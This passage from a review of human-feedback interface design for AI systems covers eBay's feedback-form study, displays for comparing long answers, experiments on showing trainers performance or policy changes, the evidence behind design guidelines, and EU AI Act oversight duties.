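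These recommendations rest on expert judgement, but measurements from other studies support some of them. For example, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded many poor takeovers, which is a good reason not to treat operators as infallible.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi surveyed design principles and open challenges in interactive reinforcement learning, in which people guide a learner during training. According to Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, that survey focuses more on the agent's algorithm. Li's survey sorts 134 papers into a map of design options, from broad patterns of collaboration down to types of algorithm. The map helps designers see their options, but it isn't a test of which works best.

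### Testing feedback forms at eBay

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) criticise the Microsoft and Google guidelines for offering little help with specific interface decisions. For example, a designer who wants to "encourage granular feedback" still has to decide where to put the button and what to write on it. The study was a collaboration between eBay and researchers at the International Computer Science Institute and the University of California, Berkeley.

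They first inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude and several shopping assistants. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI feature. Almost all the others asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or for details about it. Some products asked for both kinds on the web but only for negative feedback on a phone. If a developer pooled the data from such a product, the phone version would appear worse even if its users were just as satisfied.

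Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, product managers and legal experts, evaluated the feedback tools of 12 products against a list of usability criteria. Each employee reviewed three products. Frik and colleagues then built a prototype and tested it in one-hour video interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Each participant imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it to eBay.

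The findings support the following design patterns.

| Pattern | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Thumbs directly below the output, always visible, with a bold label such as "Share feedback" | People overlook controls that appear only on hovering or after a long press |
| A label that names the object of the rating, such as "Share feedback on image" | People disagree about whether a thumb rates the latest output or the whole feature |
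| Six to eight preset reasons and an optional text box | A thumb gives no reason, and writing one takes effort |
| A separate "Report a problem" option in the menu | People with a serious problem may see the thumbs as a mere vote and look elsewhere |
| A filled thumb and a short thank-you message | People can't tell whether the product received their feedback |
| A few seconds in which to withdraw the feedback | People press the wrong button or write something in anger |

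For training, it matters most which part of the output the user is rating. Suppose a shopping assistant writes a good summary and lists three unsuitable products below it. The user presses the thumbs-down button at the bottom because of the products, but the software records a bad rating for the summary. Frik and colleagues suggest placing separate, labelled thumbs near each part or letting users choose the part in the feedback form. They did not fully test either solution, and some evaluators worried that several sets of thumbs would be confusing. If the form leaves the rated part unclear, the software could at least record it as unknown, so that a later filter can exclude the rating from training on individual parts.

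Preset reasons are easier to sort than free text, but small details of the form change what a selection means. In the first version, preset reasons were rounded buttons, and most participants were unsure whether they could select more than one or thought they couldn't. Someone who selected only "inaccurate" may therefore also have found the answer offensive. Adding "Choose all that apply" should make the data more complete. Some participants also thought that a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list, so Frik and colleagues recommend asking for "additional comments" instead.

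The wording of the reasons also needs testing. Evaluators objected to jargon such as "overactive refusal", and participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment. People who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues therefore recommend combining three options into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This makes the form easier to use, but the developer can no longer count complaints about bias separately. When people fill in the text box, their comments may identify some of these complaints.

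The guidelines recommend moving common reasons to the top of the list and removing or rewording rare ones, except for those about bias, harm and similar concerns. Serious problems should be rare, so a low count doesn't justify removing those options. People also need a second way to report such problems, because several participants with a harmful or technical scenario didn't use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at first. Placing a flag next to the buttons didn't solve this, since some participants couldn't see how it differed from a thumbs-down.

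Frik and colleagues prefer thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to five stars, which participants found vague and needlessly precise, whereas Ou and colleagues' experiment favoured a labelled scale for repeated judgements. The advice differs mainly because a shopper reacts once in passing, while Ou and colleagues' participants were comparing versions to improve a result. The eBay tests also measured what people thought of the controls, not how useful the ratings were for training.

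The prototype let people withdraw feedback through an "Unsend" link that disappeared after six seconds. Most participants thought this was long enough, but many hadn't noticed the link until the interviewer pointed it out. Software can easily support a short window by holding the feedback until the window closes. Withdrawal a week later is much harder, because the software may already have turned the rating into preference pairs and trained on them. If each record had an identifier, the developer could exclude withdrawn records from future training, but this would not undo earlier updates.

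Users should also know what data they are sending with their feedback. In some products, the privacy notice appeared only after the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating had already been sent. Many participants expected eBay to receive the AI's output and the conversation that led to it, but only two mentioned data such as location or purchase history. Most thought sending the session's context was useful. Frik and colleagues recommend a brief notice next to the "Submit" button, with a link to a page dedicated to feedback data.

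The study is better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 13 participants runs into it is $1 - 0.9^{13} \approx 75\%$. All participants noticed thumbs below the output, but up to a fifth of users could still miss them, even if all 13 participants saw this layout. Participants were also looking for a way to report a problem because the researchers had asked them to, so ordinary users who are busy shopping would probably notice less.

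The sample was also narrow, as all 13 participants were eBay users in the United States, aged 36 to 70, and all 24 evaluators worked for eBay. The inspected products were free, popular and available in English, and the list reflects how they worked in March 2025. eBay funded the academic researchers and edited the paper to protect confidential information, although only researchers from outside eBay ran and analysed the user tests. Nobody measured whether the new form increased the amount of feedback or improved a model.

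### Helping people judge a long answer

A complicated answer is still hard to judge when the form is clear. Shi describes DxHF, an interface designed to make pairs of chatbot answers easier to judge. A language model extracts the factual claims from both answers, and the software fades the less relevant claims and links similar ones with a keyword. The person can then compare the answers claim by claim before choosing one, or switch back to the full text.

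The training data is still an ordinary preference pair, so a developer could use such a display without changing the reward model. But if the model that extracts the claims leaves out a false one, someone who reads only the list won't see the error. The original text should therefore stay easy to access, as it does in DxHF.

### What should the system tell people back?

Microsoft, Google and the robot researchers all want people to see what their feedback does. A display can also change how people give feedback. Li, Hung and colleagues tested this in 2013 in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. They asked volunteers to train an agent to play Tetris with positive and negative ratings over up to seven days. The analysis covers 51 people, each randomly assigned to one of three screens. One showed only the game, another added a bar chart of the lines the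 agent had cleared in each game, and the third showed how uncertain the agent was about each move.

| Screen | People | Ratings compared with the plain screen | Average lines per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | – | 927 |
| Game and performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645 |

Both charts significantly increased the number of ratings. On average, agents played best when their trainers saw performance and worst when their trainers saw uncertainty. However, neither group differed significantly from agents trained with the plain screen (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so chance could explain both gaps. According to the paper's summary, showing performance improved the agent, but the data support this only weakly. They show more firmly that many more ratings did not reliably produce a better agent.

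A likely reason is that people worked on whatever the chart measured. The software calculated uncertainty from the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards that the person had already rated:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3.$$

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. If the person rates this board, it becomes its own nearest neighbour, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. The uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the rating is right or wrong. Someone who wants shorter bars therefore has a reason to press a button often, but no extra reason to judge carefully.

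The recordings fit this explanation. People who saw uncertainty spread their ratings over a wider range of boards, including stacks that were high in the middle, which Li and colleagues think were unhelpful for learning. Within this group, people who gave more focused ratings trained better agents. This analysis came after the surprising result, so the explanation needs a separate test. The experiment doesn't show that every uncertainty display is harmful. If a display showed disagreement between reward models, for instance, the displayed value would shrink only when new labels brought the models' predictions closer together.

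### Can people tell whether an update helped?

A performance chart needs a score, and most systems that learn from people have no score as clear as lines cleared in Tetris. Such a system could instead show people how its behaviour has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people shown such changes can tell a helpful update from a harmful one in *Assessing Policy Updates*.

Their analysis covers 280 online participants, who corrected an agent in a simple grid world over five rounds. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. After each round, the software searched a small set of ready-made policies for the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. Participants then decided whether to accept the new policy. Before each decision, the researchers reminded them that updates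 could make the agent worse.

One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group was only told about the update and could not refuse the new policy.

In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. At least 9% of updates therefore helped on the corrected board without raising the average. For example, an agent might learn to collect a ball on that board but walk into lava more often on others.

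When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw it on the corrected board rejected it 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the board with the greatest contrast. If 35 of 100 updates are harmful, the first group would accept about 20 of the harmful ones and the second about 10. The warning that updates could be harmful was evidently not enough by itself.

The demonstration on the corrected board was better for judging that board. People also thought it showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour (an average rating of 5.06, compared with 4.55 for the high-contrast board). A company that chose a display by asking users which explained the change best could therefore choose the one that hides more harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards, so that people can see what their correction did and what else changed.

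The high-contrast group's final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. The differences were statistically significant, but the control group, unlike the others, could not reject an update, so comparisons with it combine two effects. At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. The high-contrast group was the only one in which participants who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't, which suggests that their trust was better founded.

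Applying this to a real product is difficult because the software chose the high-contrast board using the true score. A system that already knew the true score could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. In earlier work that Solomon and colleagues cite, researchers instead look for situations where two policies disagree. A chatbot developer could look for prompts where the old and new versions give very different answers, and ask people to compare the answers. Some of the differences would be stylistic, so the display would probably be less informative than in the grid world.

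The study also used ready-made policies and non-specialists. It doesn't show how well an experienced operator would judge a robot's new policy, or whether people would keep watching the demonstrations after the fiftieth update. If demonstrations appear as often as Claude Code's approval prompts, people may stop looking closely at them too.

### Which requirements have experiments behind them?

Designers have more reason to depart from a guideline based on opinion than from one supported by tests, though the tests so far are small or artificial.

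| Requirement | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show where the old and new behaviour differ most | Experiment by Solomon and colleagues | Grid world with a known score |
| Show the learner's performance | Experiment by Li and colleagues | More ratings, but no significant gain for the agent |
| Provide separate answers for "tie" and "I don't know" | Experiment by Ou and colleagues | No test of the effect on a learner |
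| Avoid frequent approval prompts | Observational comparison within Anthropic's study of hired testers | Testers who saw more prompts may have differed from the others |
| Use visible thumbs, clear labels, preset reasons and a reporting route | Usability tests and expert reviews by Frik and colleagues | 13 users of one company |
| Encourage granular feedback, convey consequences and provide global controls | Expert judgement, with tests of relevance and clarity by Amershi and colleagues | No test of the resulting feedback |
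| Say when feedback will take effect | Practitioners' advice from Google PAIR | No experiment reported with the advice |
| Keep the effort low and make clear what the robot needs | Expert judgement by Baraka and colleagues | No test of the recommendations as a set |

Some untested rules are still safe to follow. For example, a filled thumb that confirms a rating is easy to add and unlikely to make the data worse. Guideline 16, on conveying consequences, is riskier because the Tetris results suggest that people may adjust their ratings to whatever the interface reports. A developer should therefore test how a new display affects the learner's performance as well as the number of ratings.

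### Duties under the EU AI Act

Design guidelines are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that evaluates job applicants. One is post-market monitoring, which Frik and colleagues summarise as a duty to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime. User feedback could supply some of this data, but a thumbs-down button is unlikely to be enough because it collects only the problems that people notice and choose to report. A rejected applicant, for example, may never see the software's assessment.

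Article 14 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an interface that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the design has to help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. An approval button that people press out of habit would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

The Act uses "feedback loop" in a narrower sense than most designers do. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists applicants and learns from the ones that recruiters approve. It gets no feedback on the people it left out, so an early bias can reinforce itself even if recruiters judge every shortlisted applicant fairly. Asking recruiters to review some randomly chosen applicants from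 outside the shortlist would help reveal the bias.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current version of the Act.
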